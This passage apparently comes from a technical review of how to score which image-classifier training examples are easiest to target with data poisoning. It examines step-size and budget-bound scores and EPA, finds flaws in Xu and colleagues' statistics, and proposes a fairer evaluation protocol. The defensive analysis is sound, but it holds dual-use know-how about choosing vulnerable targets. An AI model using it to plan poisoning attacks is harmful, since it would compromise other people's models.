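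4. Stop when they are no more than 0.0001 apart, and return the one that succeeds.

Suppose the smallest sufficient step is 0.57. A step of 1 succeeds, 0.5 fails, 0.75 and 0.625 succeed, 0.5625 fails, and the interval keeps halving. Each trial needs only one prediction, and the search ends after 15 trials with a precision of 0.0001. This is ample because the average distances in the experiments are around 0.1.

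The search assumes that every step larger than a successful one also succeeds. This holds for a two-class linear classifier but may fail for a deep network, because a large step can damage the network so badly that it predicts some third class. If a step of 0.1 would work but a step of 1 overshoots, the search discards everything below 1 and starts doubling. It then returns a distance that is far too large, or never finishes if no larger step works. Starting from a tiny step and increasing it would reduce this risk.

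For each pair of target example and poison class, Xu and colleagues average $\delta$ over eight clean networks with different starting weights. Computing $\delta$ requires neither the training data nor a record of training, so someone who downloads a trained model can compute it for their own photograph. EPA, by contrast, requires many complete training runs.

### A step size and a distance

Xu and colleagues motivate the score with the hypothesis that an attack is harder when the poisoned weights lie farther from the clean ones. But $\delta$ multiplies the gradient $g$, so the weights move a distance of $\delta\,\|g\|$. Ranking two examples by $\delta$ can give the opposite order from ranking them by distance, even for the simplest classifier.

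Take a linear classifier with two classes and weights $w$. It gives an input $x$ the score $s=w\cdot x$ and predicts the true class if $s$ is positive and the poison class if $s$ is negative. Let $n=\|x\|$ be the length of the input and $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ the probability of the true class. The usual logistic loss for the wrong label is $\log(1+e^{s})$, whose gradient with respect to $w$ is $\sigma(s)\,x$. A step of size $\eta$ changes the score to

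$$s-\eta\,\sigma(s)\,n^2,$$

which reaches zero, the boundary between the classes, when

$$\eta=\frac{s}{\sigma(s)\,n^2}.$$

The gradient has length $\sigma(s)\,n$, so the weights have then moved a distance of $s/n$. For a linear classifier, this is also the smallest change of weights that takes the example to the boundary.

| | Score $s$ | Length $n$ | Step size | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
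| Example A | 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Example B | 4.5 | 4 | 0.28 | 1.13 |

B looks about twice as easy to poison as A when measured by step size, but slightly harder when measured by the distance the weights move. B's longer input produces a larger gradient, so a smaller multiple of it moves the weights farther. The published quantity is a step size, not strictly a distance. A defender who wants the distance can multiply $\delta$ by the length of $g$, which the search has already computed.

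This discrepancy probably matters less for comparing poison classes on one image. Suppose that only the final layer of a network can change, as in transfer learning with a frozen feature extractor, and that the clean network is nearly certain of the true class. The image's features have the same length $n$ whichever poison class the attacker chooses, and the gradient has almost the same length too. The step then raises the logit of the poison class and lowers that of the true class by equal amounts. Unless a third class gets in the way, the required step size is about

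$$\frac{z_{y_t}-z_{y_p}}{2n^2},$$

where $z_{y_t}$ and $z_{y_p}$ are the clean logits of the two classes. The poisoning distance thus ranks the wrong classes by their clean logits, with the highest being the easiest target.

In that simple case, a defender could get the same ranking without a search by using the clean network's confidence in each wrong class. In Xu and colleagues' transfer-learning experiments, which both versions report, the clean network's average confidence in the poison class was 0.142 for successful feature-collision attacks and 0.012 for failed ones. For bullseye polytope, the averages were 0.043 and 0.001. These averages mix different images, so they don't isolate the effect of the poison class, but they make confidence a natural baseline for more elaborate scores. When all the layers can change, the step also alters the features, so the poisoning distance may contain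 information that the logits lack.

A victim network trained from scratch starts from random weights rather than $w_c$ and ends up far from any particular clean network, so its weights never travel the distance that the score measures. The score can still be informative if examples that are easy to flip in one clean network tend to be easy to flip in others, which is presumably why Xu and colleagues average over eight clean networks.

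### A lower bound on the poison budget

The second score estimates how many poisons an attacker would need to keep the network at the weights the step leads to. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) studied this problem for attacks that aim for specified weights. They derived a minimum number of poisons for convex models, such as support vector machines and logistic regression.

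Their argument compares the attacker's desired weights with some other weights that fit the clean data better. Training will prefer the other weights unless the poisons make up the difference, and a single poison can contribute only as much as the largest gap in loss that any possible data point produces between the two. Dividing the total difference by that gap gives a minimum number of poisons. (The full formula also includes the penalty that training places on large weights.)

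Against a support vector machine that predicts incomes, one of Suya and colleagues' attacks used 1,866 poisons. The lower bound was about 1,667, so no attack could have used many fewer. Against a classifier of handwritten ones and sevens, an attack used 1,737 poisons, but the bound was only 874. They gave no bounds for logistic regression because they could only approximate the largest gap in loss.

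Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, found a bound that is easier to compute, and Xu and colleagues adopted it. Lu and colleagues call a set of weights $w$ poisoning reachable if some set of poisons makes the total gradient vanish there:

$$g(D_c)+\varepsilon_d\,g(D_p)=0.$$

Here $g(D_c)$ and $g(D_p)$ are the average gradients of the loss over the clean data and the poisons, both taken at $w$, and $\varepsilon_d$ is the number of poisons divided by the number of clean examples. At a budget of 1%, $\varepsilon_d$ and $\varepsilon$ are nearly equal. If the equation holds, the contributions of the clean data and the poisons to the gradient cancel, so a network that reached $w$ would stay there.

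The bound comes from looking only at whether each pull makes the weights grow or shrink. The inner product $\langle w,g(D_c)\rangle$ is the rate at which the loss on the clean data rises as all the weights grow in proportion. If it is positive, the clean data pull the weights inwards, and the poisons must push them outwards by the same amount. The outward push from each poison is limited. In a two-class linear model, it is greatest when the model gives the poison's label a probability of about 78%. A misclassified poison pulls inwards in such a model, and one already classified with near certainty hardly pulls at all.

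With $c$ classes and the standard cross-entropy loss, Lu and colleagues prove that the maximum push is $\mathcal{W}((c-1)/e)$. Lambert's function $\mathcal{W}$ is defined by $\mathcal{W}(a)\,e^{\mathcal{W}(a)}=a$, so $\mathcal{W}(a)$ is the number that gives $a$ when multiplied by its own exponential. Dividing the inward pull by this maximum gives the budget lower bound:

$$\varepsilon_d\ \ge\ \tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w,\,g(D_c)\rangle}{\mathcal{W}\big((c-1)/e\big)},\ 0\right\}.$$

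The maximum with zero covers the case in which the clean data already push outwards, so that the inequality demands no poisons.

Xu and colleagues print the denominator as $\mathcal{W}(c-1/e)$, which is about 1.72 for ten classes, while the original expression gives about 1.10. The printed version seems to have a misplaced bracket, because for two classes it gives about 0.76 instead of the 0.28 that Lu and colleagues derive directly. The error cannot change a ranking, because every case has the same denominator. If Xu and colleagues also used the printed version in their calculations, the correct bounds are about 1.6 times as large as the published ones.

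To apply the formula, they compute the average gradient over the entire clean training set at $w_p=w_c-\delta g$, the weights just after the smallest successful step. This score therefore requires the training data, unlike the poisoning distance. They compute it for one clean network instead of eight.

The bound $\tau$ can be positive only if the network misclassifies some training examples after the step. When a network classifies an example correctly, the true class has the highest logit, so scaling up all the logits can only reduce that example's loss. If the network still classifies the whole training set correctly after the step, the inner product over the final layer's weights is therefore at most zero, and so is $\tau$. The poisoning distance measures how large a step the target example needs, while the bound is sensitive to how much that step worsens the fit to the rest of the data.

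### What the bound can and cannot rule out

For linear models with two classes, the condition is both necessary and sufficient if the attacker may use any poisons. For linear models with more classes and for neural networks, Lu and colleagues prove only that it is necessary. A budget below $\tau$ cannot make the weights reachable, but a budget above it may not be enough. Limiting the attacker to faint changes and correct labels can only make the task harder, so the condition remains necessary.

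Their extension to neural networks takes the inner product over only the final layer's weights. Xu and colleagues write it with all the network's weights and do not mention this restriction. If they also calculated it that way, the score may still be useful, but the theorem does not prove that it is a lower bound.

A more basic limitation is that the bound applies to one set of weights, while the attacker can use any set that misclassifies the target. Lu and colleagues give an example using logistic regression on three data points. To produce one set of weights, the poisons would have to number at least 67% of the clean data. Halving those weights leaves every prediction the same but lowers the threshold to zero, because clean training already produces the halved weights. In their experiments on handwritten digits, halving the target weights also cut the threshold roughly in half, from 1.15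 to 0.54 for logistic regression and from 0.98 to 0.42 for a convolutional network.

An attacker can do much of the intended damage without reaching the chosen weights. Lu and colleagues picked weights for a ResNet-18 that lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21.69 percentage points, and calculated a threshold of 1.29 poisons per clean example for reaching them. They used the two-class constant for this threshold because they found it a better guide in practice. The proven ten-class bound is about four times smaller, or roughly 0.3. Their attack used only 0.03 poisons per clean example, too few to produce the chosen weights, yet it lowered the accuracy by 13.73 points, almost two thirds of the intended drop.

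In the first version of Xu and colleagues' paper, the average bounds for targeted attacks with the hardest and easiest poison classes lie between 0.04% and 0.34% of the training set, while the attacks used 1%. A minimum of 0.34% cannot explain why an attack fails at 1%, so these averages set no threshold between success and failure. With the two-class constant that Lu and colleagues preferred, the largest average would exceed 1%, but about two thirds of the attacks in that group succeeded at 1%. With either constant, the score is usable only for ranking cases, and experiments have to show how useful that ranking is.

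The theorem also covers only an attacker who adds poisons, whereas the targeted attacks replace clean images. In a small test on handwritten digits at a 3% budget, Lu and colleagues found that replacing randomly chosen images made their attack only slightly stronger. For example, logistic regression lost 23.10 points of accuracy instead of 22.97. They note that an attacker who removed the most important images might do better.

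Both scores also depend on the scale of the weights. In the linear example, doubling every weight would double the distance $s/n$ without changing any prediction. A defender should therefore compare scores between networks trained in the same way, and not treat a higher average $\delta$ in another architecture as evidence that the architecture is safer.

### How well the scores rank poison classes

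Xu and colleagues tested both scores against their gradient-matching attacks on networks trained from scratch. For each true class, they compared the average scores for the poison classes with the lowest and highest mean ASR. They left out pairs of image and poison class for which a clean network already misclassified the image as the poison class. If the scores work, both should be larger for the hardest poison class. The figures below come from the first version, with the budget bound converted to a percentage of the training set.

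| True class | ASR, hardest / easiest | Poisoning distance, hardest / easiest | Budget bound, hardest / easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 57% / 74% | 0.119 / 0.105 | 0.237% / 0.190% |
| Car | 83% / 90% | 0.124 / 0.112 | 0.171% / 0.097% |
| Bird | 60% / 84% | 0.114 / 0.097 | 0.237% / 0.140% |
| Cat | 92% / 99% | 0.093 / 0.095 (wrong order) | 0.049% / 0.043% |
| Deer | 86% / 99% | 0.123 / 0.092 | 0.221% / 0.117% |
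| Dog | 91% / 98% | 0.115 / 0.102 | 0.095% / 0.246% (wrong order) |
| Frog | 83% / 98% | 0.137 / 0.112 | 0.197% / 0.158% |
| Horse | 69% / 87% | 0.106 / 0.137 (wrong order) | 0.081% / 0.123% (wrong order) |
| Ship | 67% / 93% | 0.119 / 0.085 | 0.336% / 0.232% |
| Truck | 80% / 95% | 0.125 / 0.106 | 0.130% / 0.058% |

Each score gets eight of the ten true classes right. The poisoning distance is wrong for cats and horses, and the budget bound is wrong for dogs and horses. Random guessing would get at least eight right about 5% of the time, so this is moderate evidence for each score. The two results are not independent, because the bound is calculated at weights that the poisoning distance determines.

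Xu and colleagues explain the exceptions by noting that the hardest and easiest poison classes for cats and dogs have similar ASRs, which makes them difficult to tell apart. That is plausible, although the gap for cars is just as small and both scores order those classes correctly. It does not explain horses, whose ASR gap of 18 points is the third largest in the table. The average distances for horses differ by 0.031 in the wrong direction, which is about the size of the correctly ordered difference for deer.

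Even when the average distances fall in the right order, they can predict individual cases poorly. For planes, the distances have a standard deviation of 0.042 for the hardest poison class and 0.030 for the easiest, while the averages differ by only 0.014. If the distances were independent and roughly normal, a randomly chosen attack on the hardest class would have a larger distance than one on the easiest class about 61% of the time. Even for ships, where the separation is clearest, this would happen about 76% of the time.

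The budget bound is more erratic. Its standard deviation exceeds its average in all 20 cases in the table, and since it can't be negative, most of its values must be small and a few very large. For cars and their hardest poison class, the average is 0.17% and the standard deviation is 0.62%. A few extreme values could reverse the order of two averages, which may have happened with dogs. Medians would have been a better summary, and averaging the bound over several clean networks might have made it less variable.

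Comparing poison classes for the same image eliminates the differences between images, which cause some of this spread. Nine wrong classes form 36 pairs, so 1,000 images give 36,000 pairs. For each pair, Xu and colleagues calculated the difference in ASR and the difference in poisoning distance. They plotted the average difference in distance for each of the nine possible differences in ASR. They found a correlation and concluded that the poisoning distance is generally reliable even for pairwise differences.

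The plot does not support such a strong conclusion. Each point is an average over many pairs, so the trend can be smooth even if the distance often ranks individual pairs incorrectly. Xu and colleagues do not report the share of pairs in which the class with the smaller distance is easier to attack, which a defender would want to know. The 36 pairs for each image are also combinations of just nine results, so the 36,000 pairs provide much less evidence than 36,000 independent comparisons would. And every image has all 36 pairs, so the earlier screening cannot have removed any, which suggests that the comparison includes cases in which a clean network already predicted the poison class. In those cases the distance is nearly zero and the attack is likely to succeed, so they would strengthen the correlation without showing that the score can predict a real change.

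In their last test, Xu and colleagues checked whether the class-specific scores add anything to EPA. Within each of the high-EPA and low-EPA groups, they ranked the cases by EPA, by poisoning distance and by budget bound, then divided each ranking into ten equal tiers. If a score is informative, the mean ASR should change steadily from one tier to the next. They found that the tiers based on the two class-specific scores covered a much wider range of ASR than those based on EPA.

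This test put EPA at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues had selected the images for their extreme EPAs, so EPA varied little within each group, and it gives all nine attacks on an image the same value. The test therefore supports using the new scores to supplement EPA, but it does not show that they would outperform EPA on a random sample of images. It also compares different images, and step size and distance can rank them differently, as they did for examples A and B. Repeating the test with $\delta\,\|g\|$ in place of $\delta$ would show whether the distance in the original hypothesis predicts attacks better than the step size that Xu and colleagues measured.

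## Testing a score against real attacks

A score computed from clean training is only a guess at how hard each example is to poison until someone attacks the examples. In the earliest such test, Shafahi and colleagues used a simple score, a clean network's confidence in its own answer. They gave the familiar argument that images near the boundary between classes are easy to flip. They also reasoned that unusual images lie apart from most of the training data, so the boundary can move there without reducing the network's accuracy much elsewhere.

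Shafahi and colleagues used a scaled-down AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, which classified 74.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Their attack succeeded on 70% of the 50 airplanes classified with the least confidence and 53% of random ones. They do not state the size of the random group, but it was probably 30, because 53% matches 16 out of 30 and they ran 30 random trials per setting elsewhere in the same experiment. They would have needed about 125 airplanes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 17 points.

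The sample was small, but the comparison group was random, so the gap estimates what an attacker gains by using the score instead of choosing at random. The low-confidence group also contained no airplanes that the clean network already misclassified, so every success in that group required the attack to change the prediction. The random group may have lacked this safeguard, in which case a few airplanes that the clean network already classified as frogs could have raised its success rate.

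The test was also easier than it would have been if the victim network had trained from scratch. The victim started from the same trained weights that had produced the confidence values, and trained for only ten more epochs. The score therefore described the network under attack, whereas EPA has to apply to networks that start from new random weights.

### Seventy-two thousand attacks

Xu and colleagues tested EPA, the share of clean epochs and runs that classify an example correctly, on a much larger scale, using the same gradient-matching attacks as in their comparison of poison classes. With the 50 highest-EPA and 50 lowest-EPA images from each of the ten true classes, nine poison classes per image and eight ResNet-18 networks per attack, the total is

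$$(50+50)\times 10\times 9\times 8 = 72{,}000$$

attacks. Each took up to 1 hour 40 minutes, so the experiment may have used as much as 120,000 hours of computing on graphics processors.

High-EPA images had a lower mean ASR than low-EPA images in every class. For planes, the 2026 revision reports a mean ASR of 47.28% for the high-EPA group and 93.83% for the low-EPA group.

The gaps for cats and dogs are small. In the first version, Xu and colleagues explain that these two classes are harder to classify and so easier to poison in general. A 1% budget is enough to poison nearly all cats and dogs, whatever their EPA, which leaves little room for a difference between the groups. Ranking within each class may also contribute, because the 50 highest-EPA cats come from an unstable class and may still be less stable than the 50 highest-EPA cars.

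The three cars whose EPAs appeared earlier show the pattern for single images. Each was the target of 72 attacks, so the published percentages convert exactly into counts.

| Car | EPA | ASR | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.9988 | 22.22% | 16 of 72 |
| Medium EPA | 0.6775 | 90.28% | 65 of 72 |
| Low EPA | 0.0275 | 98.61% | 71 of 72 |

The medium car is almost as easy to poison as the low one, although clean networks classified it correctly 25 times as often. Xu and colleagues chose these three images as illustrations, so the images cannot establish the shape of the relationship between clean accuracy and difficulty of poisoning, but other results below show the same shape.

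### Why extremes flatter a score

CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the experiment covers only the top 5% and bottom 5% of each class. A large gap between these groups is good evidence that EPA is related to poisoning difficulty, but much weaker evidence that EPA ranks ordinary images well, because even a slight trend produces a visible difference between groups this far apart.

Suppose that a score follows a bell curve and that ASR changes with it along a straight line, with random scatter around the line. The correlation $r$ measures how closely the points follow the line, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 or −1 for a perfect one. The average of the top 5% is then about 4.1 standard deviations above the average of the bottom 5%. If a researcher throws away the middle 90% and calculates the correlation from the extremes alone, the result is

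$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1+r^2(k^2-1)}},$$

where $k$ is the factor by which the selection increases the standard deviation of the score, here about 2.1. A true correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.55. The share of the variation in ASR that the score accounts for, which is the square of the correlation, rises from 9% to 30%. The score has not become any better at ranking images. The researcher has only removed the cases that it finds difficult.

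A defender who wants to rank every image in a test set needs to know the correlation for ordinary images. The first version, which Xu and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, has no test on randomly chosen targets, but the 2026 revision adds one.

### Two hundred random planes

Xu and colleagues drew 200 planes at random. For two attacks, gradient matching and bullseye polytope, they calculated the correlation of ASR with EPA and with DPS, the label-free score that measures how often networks agree on one class. All four correlations are negative, as their hypothesis predicts. They conclude that DPS is a reliable substitute for EPA.

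They give no intervals, but the correlation and the number of targets are enough to compute approximate ones. The standard method transforms the correlation to $z=\operatorname{artanh}(r)$, whose standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$, or 0.071 for 200 targets. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and transforming back gives the 95% intervals below.

| Attack | Score | Correlation with ASR | Variance explained | Approximate 95% interval |
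|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | EPA | −0.144 | 2.1% | −0.28 to −0.01 |
| Gradient matching | DPS | −0.095 | 0.9% | −0.23 to 0.04 |
| Bullseye polytope | EPA | −0.511 | 26.1% | −0.61 to −0.40 |
| Bullseye polytope | DPS | −0.390 | 15.2% | −0.50 to −0.27 |

Under gradient matching, the attack that produced the large gap for planes, EPA explains about 2% of the variation between random planes. Using EPA to predict each plane's ASR would reduce the typical error by about 1% compared with guessing the average for every plane. If EPA and ASR both followed bell curves, the plane with the lower EPA would be the easier target in about 55% of random pairs under gradient matching and about 67% under bullseye polytope, compared with 50% by chance.

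The interval for DPS under gradient matching includes zero, so these data neither establish nor rule out a link between DPS and that attack's success. The claim that DPS is a reliable substitute has reasonable support for bullseye polytope but almost none for gradient matching, where EPA itself only just meets the usual significance threshold.

These intervals are rough because neither EPA nor ASR follows a bell curve. Both have a maximum of 1, and many planes are close to it. Xu and colleagues also do not say how many poison classes or trials they used for each plane. If each plane had a single trial, its ASR could only be 0 or 1, and chance variation in that training run would weaken the measured correlation. Based on the spread of the 900 plane attacks described earlier, a true correlation might shrink by about a third. An EPA correlation of about −0.2 would still be weak.

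### Reconciling the gap with the correlation

The gap of 46.55 points between extreme planes seems hard to reconcile with a correlation of −0.144 between random ones, even allowing for the selection. The first 100 planes had an average success rate of about 79%, and success rates with a mean near that cannot have a standard deviation above about 41 points. Under the straight-line model, a correlation of −0.144 would then give a gap of at most about 24 points between the top and bottom 5%. Chance may explain part of the difference between this limit and the observed gap. With a correlation of −0.28, the outer end of the interval, the model could just produce the observed gap, but only if every plane were poisoned either always or never.

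A curve fits the relationship between EPA and ASR better than a line. The first 100 planes in the test set are close to a random sample, and their mean ASR of 78.94% lies about two thirds of the way from the high-EPA group to the low-EPA group. In a smaller experiment that tried to make models classify planes as birds, Xu and colleagues found a mean ASR of 46.8% for planes with an average EPA of 0.9955, and 90.5% for planes with an average EPA of 0.9249. The 90.5% is close to the 93.83% for the lowest-EPA planes, although the 93.83% is an average over all nine poison classes. Most of the rise in ASR may therefore happen as EPA falls from 1 to about 0.9.

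If so, EPA is better at picking out a resistant minority than at ranking the other examples. Even within that minority, resistance varies. The ASRs of the high-EPA planes in the "bird" experiment have a standard deviation of 37 points, so some of the most stable planes must still be easy to poison.

An attack that succeeds too often also limits how well any score can predict. More than half of the 900 attacks on the first 100 planes had an ASR of 100%, so there are no differences in ASR among them to predict. Some may be harder than others, but a 1% budget is too large to show it.

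### Successes that need no attack

If a clean network already assigns the target example to the poison class, the attack counts as a success even though the poison wasn't needed. These trivial successes are a particular problem for testing EPA, because a low EPA means that clean networks often misclassify the example. A score that only identified misclassified images would therefore seem to predict poisoning, at least when the poison class is a wrong class that clean networks already favour.

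The size of this effect depends on how many poison classes the test includes. Let $q(y)$ be the share of fully trained clean networks that assign the target example to class $y$. An attacker who added no poison at all would have an average success rate over the nine wrong classes of

$$\frac{1}{9}\sum_{y\neq y_t} q(y)=\frac{1-q(y_t)}{9}\le\frac{1}{9}.$$

A clean network predicts only one class for each image, so its prediction can match at most one of the nine poison classes. Trivial successes, where the clean network already predicts the poison class, can therefore add at most 11 percentage points to an image's mean attack success rate (ASR) over all nine classes, compared with up to 100 if only one poison class were tested.

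When Xu and colleagues tested the poisoning distance and the budget lower bound, they screened out 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of target example and poison class. Neither version of the paper reports the same screening for the comparison between high and low EPA, and the results for the low-EPA car suggest that there was none. Its ASR of 98.61% can only be 71 successes out of 72 attacks. Removing even one poison class would have left at most 64 attacks, and no number of successes out of 64 or fewer gives that percentage. Clean networks misclassified this car in 3,890 of 4,000 predictions, so screening would almost certainly have removed at least one of its nine poison classes.

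Still, trivial successes cannot explain the gap for planes. If clean networks always predicted one poison class for every low-EPA plane, removing that class would lower the group's mean ASR only from 93.83% to about 93.1%, because the attacks on the other eight classes must also have succeeded nearly every time. If all 1,135 trivial pairs came from low-EPA images and were spread evenly over the classes, they would make up a quarter of the low-EPA pairs, and removing them would still leave a mean of about 92% for planes. Similarly, clean networks may have already predicted one or two of the low-EPA car's poison classes, but gradient matching also moved the car to all the others.

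The correlations for the 200 random planes are more vulnerable to this problem. Xu and colleagues do not report whether they removed trivial cases there, and give no mean ASR for either attack. When an attack rarely works, trivial successes can make up a large share of all successes, and they occur only among images that clean networks misclassify. Bullseye polytope succeeded 3.75% of the time when Geiping and colleagues used it against networks trained from scratch. If it was similarly weak against the 200 planes, part of the strong correlation between its success rate and EPA could reflect the errors of clean networks rather than the effect of poison.

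Removing trivial cases also requires a sensible rule. Xu and colleagues dropped a pair if any of their clean training runs ended with the network predicting the poison class, a rule that the first version of their paper describes more precisely than the revision. With 100 runs, this rule is very strict. An image that clean networks assign to the poison class only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of being dropped, although an attacker who raises that 2% to 100% has plainly achieved something. The rule removes trivial successes, but it also removes many of the borderline images on which a difficulty score should be most useful.

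For transfer learning, Xu and colleagues instead restricted both groups to images that every clean run classified correctly at its final epoch. High-EPA images were still much harder to poison than low-EPA ones, which is stronger evidence that the connection does not depend on trivial successes. But this restriction is just as strict, and it excludes every image with an unstable final prediction.

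A third option keeps all the pairs and subtracts the rate at which clean networks already predict the poison class, giving $\mathrm{ASR}-q(y_p)$. An image that clean networks always assign to the poison class gets zero, and one whose rate rises from 2% to 100% after poisoning gets 0.98. The clean runs used to compute EPA also provide $q(y_p)$, so the subtraction requires no additional training. But it limits the values that borderline images can reach, because a pair that starts at 60% can gain at most 40 points. A researcher could therefore drop the pairs whose images clean networks usually assign to the poison class and subtract $q(y_p)$ from the rest.

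### Does final confidence predict difficulty?

EPA requires many training runs, so it should be compared with a score that takes less compute. The obvious candidate is a trained network's confidence in the true class, which is close to the score that Shafahi and colleagues used. Xu and colleagues compared the two scores in the experiment where the attack pushed planes towards "bird".

| Group | Final confidence in "plane" | Average EPA | Mean ASR |
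|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.9985 | 0.9955 | 46.8% |
| Lower EPA | 0.9999 | 0.9249 | 90.5% |

The two groups have nearly the same confidence, and the group with slightly higher confidence is much easier to poison, when it should be harder if confidence predicted difficulty. Xu and colleagues conclude that final confidence does not predict poisoning difficulty and that a prediction needs the whole course of training.

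A footnote weakens this conclusion considerably. The lower-EPA group included only planes with a final confidence above 0.98, which excluded exactly the planes that a confidence score would have marked as vulnerable. Similarly, height would appear to matter very little to success at basketball if a researcher compared only players over two metres tall. The spread of confidence in the lower-EPA group is just 0.00003, which suggests that the selection was even narrower in practice than the stated threshold.

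Among plane images with final confidence close to 1, those with a lower EPA were much easier to poison, so EPA contains information that a saturated confidence score lacks. Saturated scores are common because modern networks are very confident about most of their test images. But the comparison covers only one true class and one poison class, and Xu and colleagues do not state the number of planes in each group.

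Testing confidence properly would require airplanes with similar EPAs but different confidences, or a random sample in which both scores vary freely. The result from Shafahi and colleagues hints that confidence might do better in such a test. Their network got a quarter of its test images wrong, so its confidence probably varied much more from one airplane to another. The airplanes it was least confident about were easier targets, although the gap could be due to chance.

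The softmax function is partly responsible for the saturation because it squeezes large differences in the raw scores into tiny differences near 1. Confidences of 0.9985 and 0.9999 both round to 1.00, but their log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of the true class divided by that of all the others) are about 6.5 and 9.2. A comparison that used the margin between raw scores would be fairer to the alternative that takes less compute, though it might not change the outcome.

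The same difficulty affects the two baselines that Xu and colleagues used in the first version to predict the easiest poison class for each true class. These baselines are the final confidence in the poison class and the share of predictions for it. Final confidence ordered the hardest and easiest poison classes correctly for four of the ten true classes, with one tie. The share of predictions did so for only one, with three ties. The poisoning distance and the budget bound were each correct for eight.

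These baselines apparently used the same screened pairs as the main comparison, because the ASRs are identical. The screening had removed every pair for which a clean network predicted the poison class at the end of training. The average confidences for the remaining pairs were between 0.000 and 0.003, which left almost no differences to compare. The poisoning distance may well be the better score, but a test on these pairs cannot show by how much, because the screening removed most of the cases where confidence would have been informative.

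### A protocol for a fair test

A researcher who wants to know how well a score works can avoid most of these problems with the following steps.

1. **Fix the scores first.** Compute the score and at least one cheap alternative, such as the final margin, from clean runs before attacking anything. Use the same targets for all of them.
2. **Draw the targets at random.** Sample within each true class, and give each target a randomly chosen poison class. A researcher who also wants to study the extremes can attack additional high-scoring and low-scoring images, but should report them separately.
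3. **Deal with trivial cases.** Use the clean runs to estimate how often a network predicts the poison class without any attack. Drop the pairs in which it usually does, state the threshold and the number dropped, and subtract the clean rate from the ASR of the others.
4. **Choose an informative budget.** Attack a few other images at several budgets and pick one with a mean ASR near 50%. At a 1% budget, Xu and colleagues poisoned high-EPA dogs 96.3% of the time and low-EPA dogs 98.8%, which says almost nothing about EPA. At 0.25% the figures were 58.8% and 95.0%.
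5. **Report a rank correlation with an interval.** Replace the scores and the success rates with their ranks before calculating the correlation, and give tied values the same average rank. Do this separately for each true class before averaging.

Ranks suit this purpose because a defender mainly wants to know which images to examine first. They also work better when the relationship is curved. Planes with EPAs of 0.93 and 0.99 are almost the same distance from the average on the original scale, but they may be hundreds of places apart in the ranking, and ASR seems to change most in this range. A rank correlation for the 200 random planes might therefore be stronger than −0.144.

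Separating the true classes also prevents a misleading correlation between EPA and ASR. Cats are harder to classify and easier to poison than most other classes, so in a mixed sample EPA could correlate with ASR just because it distinguishes cats from cars, even if it could not predict which cats are easier to poison.

The confidence interval for the correlation should come from resampling whole target examples. Nine attacks on one plane share whatever makes that plane easy or difficult to poison, so treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow. The bootstrap, a standard method, repeatedly draws a new sample of targets with replacement, keeps all the attacks on each target together, and recalculates the correlation. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, without assuming a normal distribution.

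The number of targets matters more than the number of trials per target. Huang and colleagues attacked 20 airplanes, and with that few targets a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be distinguishable from zero, however many networks the researcher retrains for each. Detecting a true correlation of −0.144 with 80% probability takes about 375 targets, while detecting one of −0.5 takes about 30.

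Testing 375 targets with one poison class and eight trials per target would require 3,000 attacks. The main EPA experiment used 72,000 attacks and covered 1,000 images. If Xu and colleagues had drawn those images at random, 100 from each class, the same number of attacks could have measured the overall correlation to within about 0.06.

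## Checking that a score holds for other attacks, budgets, models and data sets

Most of the evidence for EPA so far comes from gradient matching at a 1% budget, against ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. A defender rarely knows which attack to expect and may use a different network and different data. Xu and colleagues therefore varied the attack, budget, network and data set, mostly with far fewer targets than in their main experiment.

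### Attacks on a frozen feature extractor

Xu and colleagues tested feature collision and bullseye polytope in transfer learning. They froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related data set with 100 classes, and trained a new final layer on 250 images from each CIFAR-10 class, or 2,500 in total. At a 1% budget, the attacker controls 25 of these images. They used the soft version of EPA, which is based on confidence. Both groups of targets contained only images that every clean run classified correctly at its final epoch, which rules out nearly all trivial successes. They ran each attack once because the network's starting point hardly varies in this set-up.

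| Attack | ASR, high EPA | ASR, low EPA | Mean EPA where the attack succeeded | Mean EPA where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 1.2% | 28.4% | 0.411 | 0.725 |
| Bullseye polytope | 49.8% | 94.7% | 0.589 | 0.912 |

EPA clearly separates the groups for both attacks. The gap in percentage points is wider for bullseye polytope, but feature collision rarely succeeds, so odds (successes divided by failures) give a fairer comparison. The odds of success were about 33 times as high for low-EPA images as for high-EPA images under feature collision, and 18 times as high under bullseye polytope.

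The table also shows that EPA is a poor measure of absolute risk. Bullseye polytope succeeded on high-EPA images more often than feature collision did on low-EPA ones. A defender can use EPA to compare two images under the same attack, but can't assume that an image with a high EPA is safe.

The mean EPAs add almost no information beyond the success rates, although Xu and colleagues cite them as further evidence that the score distinguishes successful attacks from failed ones. If the high-EPA group has an average EPA of 0.97, the low-EPA group has an average of 0.39, and EPA is unrelated to success within either group, the means calculated from the success rates are within 0.003 of all four published ones. The results are strong evidence that the two extremes differ, but no evidence that EPA can rank the images within each group.

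Feature collision also lowered confidence in the true class by an average of 0.048 for high-EPA images and 0.198 for low-EPA ones. This fourfold difference may be an effect of the softmax function, which compresses differences near 1. If the high-EPA images started at a confidence of 0.97 and the low-EPA ones at 0.80, lowering the log-odds of both by 1 would reduce confidence by about 0.05 and 0.20. Xu and colleagues do not report the starting values. If those values were similar to these, the poisons lowered the log-odds of both groups about equally, and low-EPA images flipped more often because they started closer to the boundary.

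Bullseye polytope lowered confidence in the true class by an average of 0.750 for low-EPA images, so the clean networks' average confidence in the true class must have been at least 0.75 for these images at the end of training. The images' average EPA over the whole of training was probably only about 0.39, so the networks apparently learned them slowly but reached fairly high confidence by the end. A defender who looked only at the finished network would have had less reason to worry about these images.

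### Moving the boundary or moving the features

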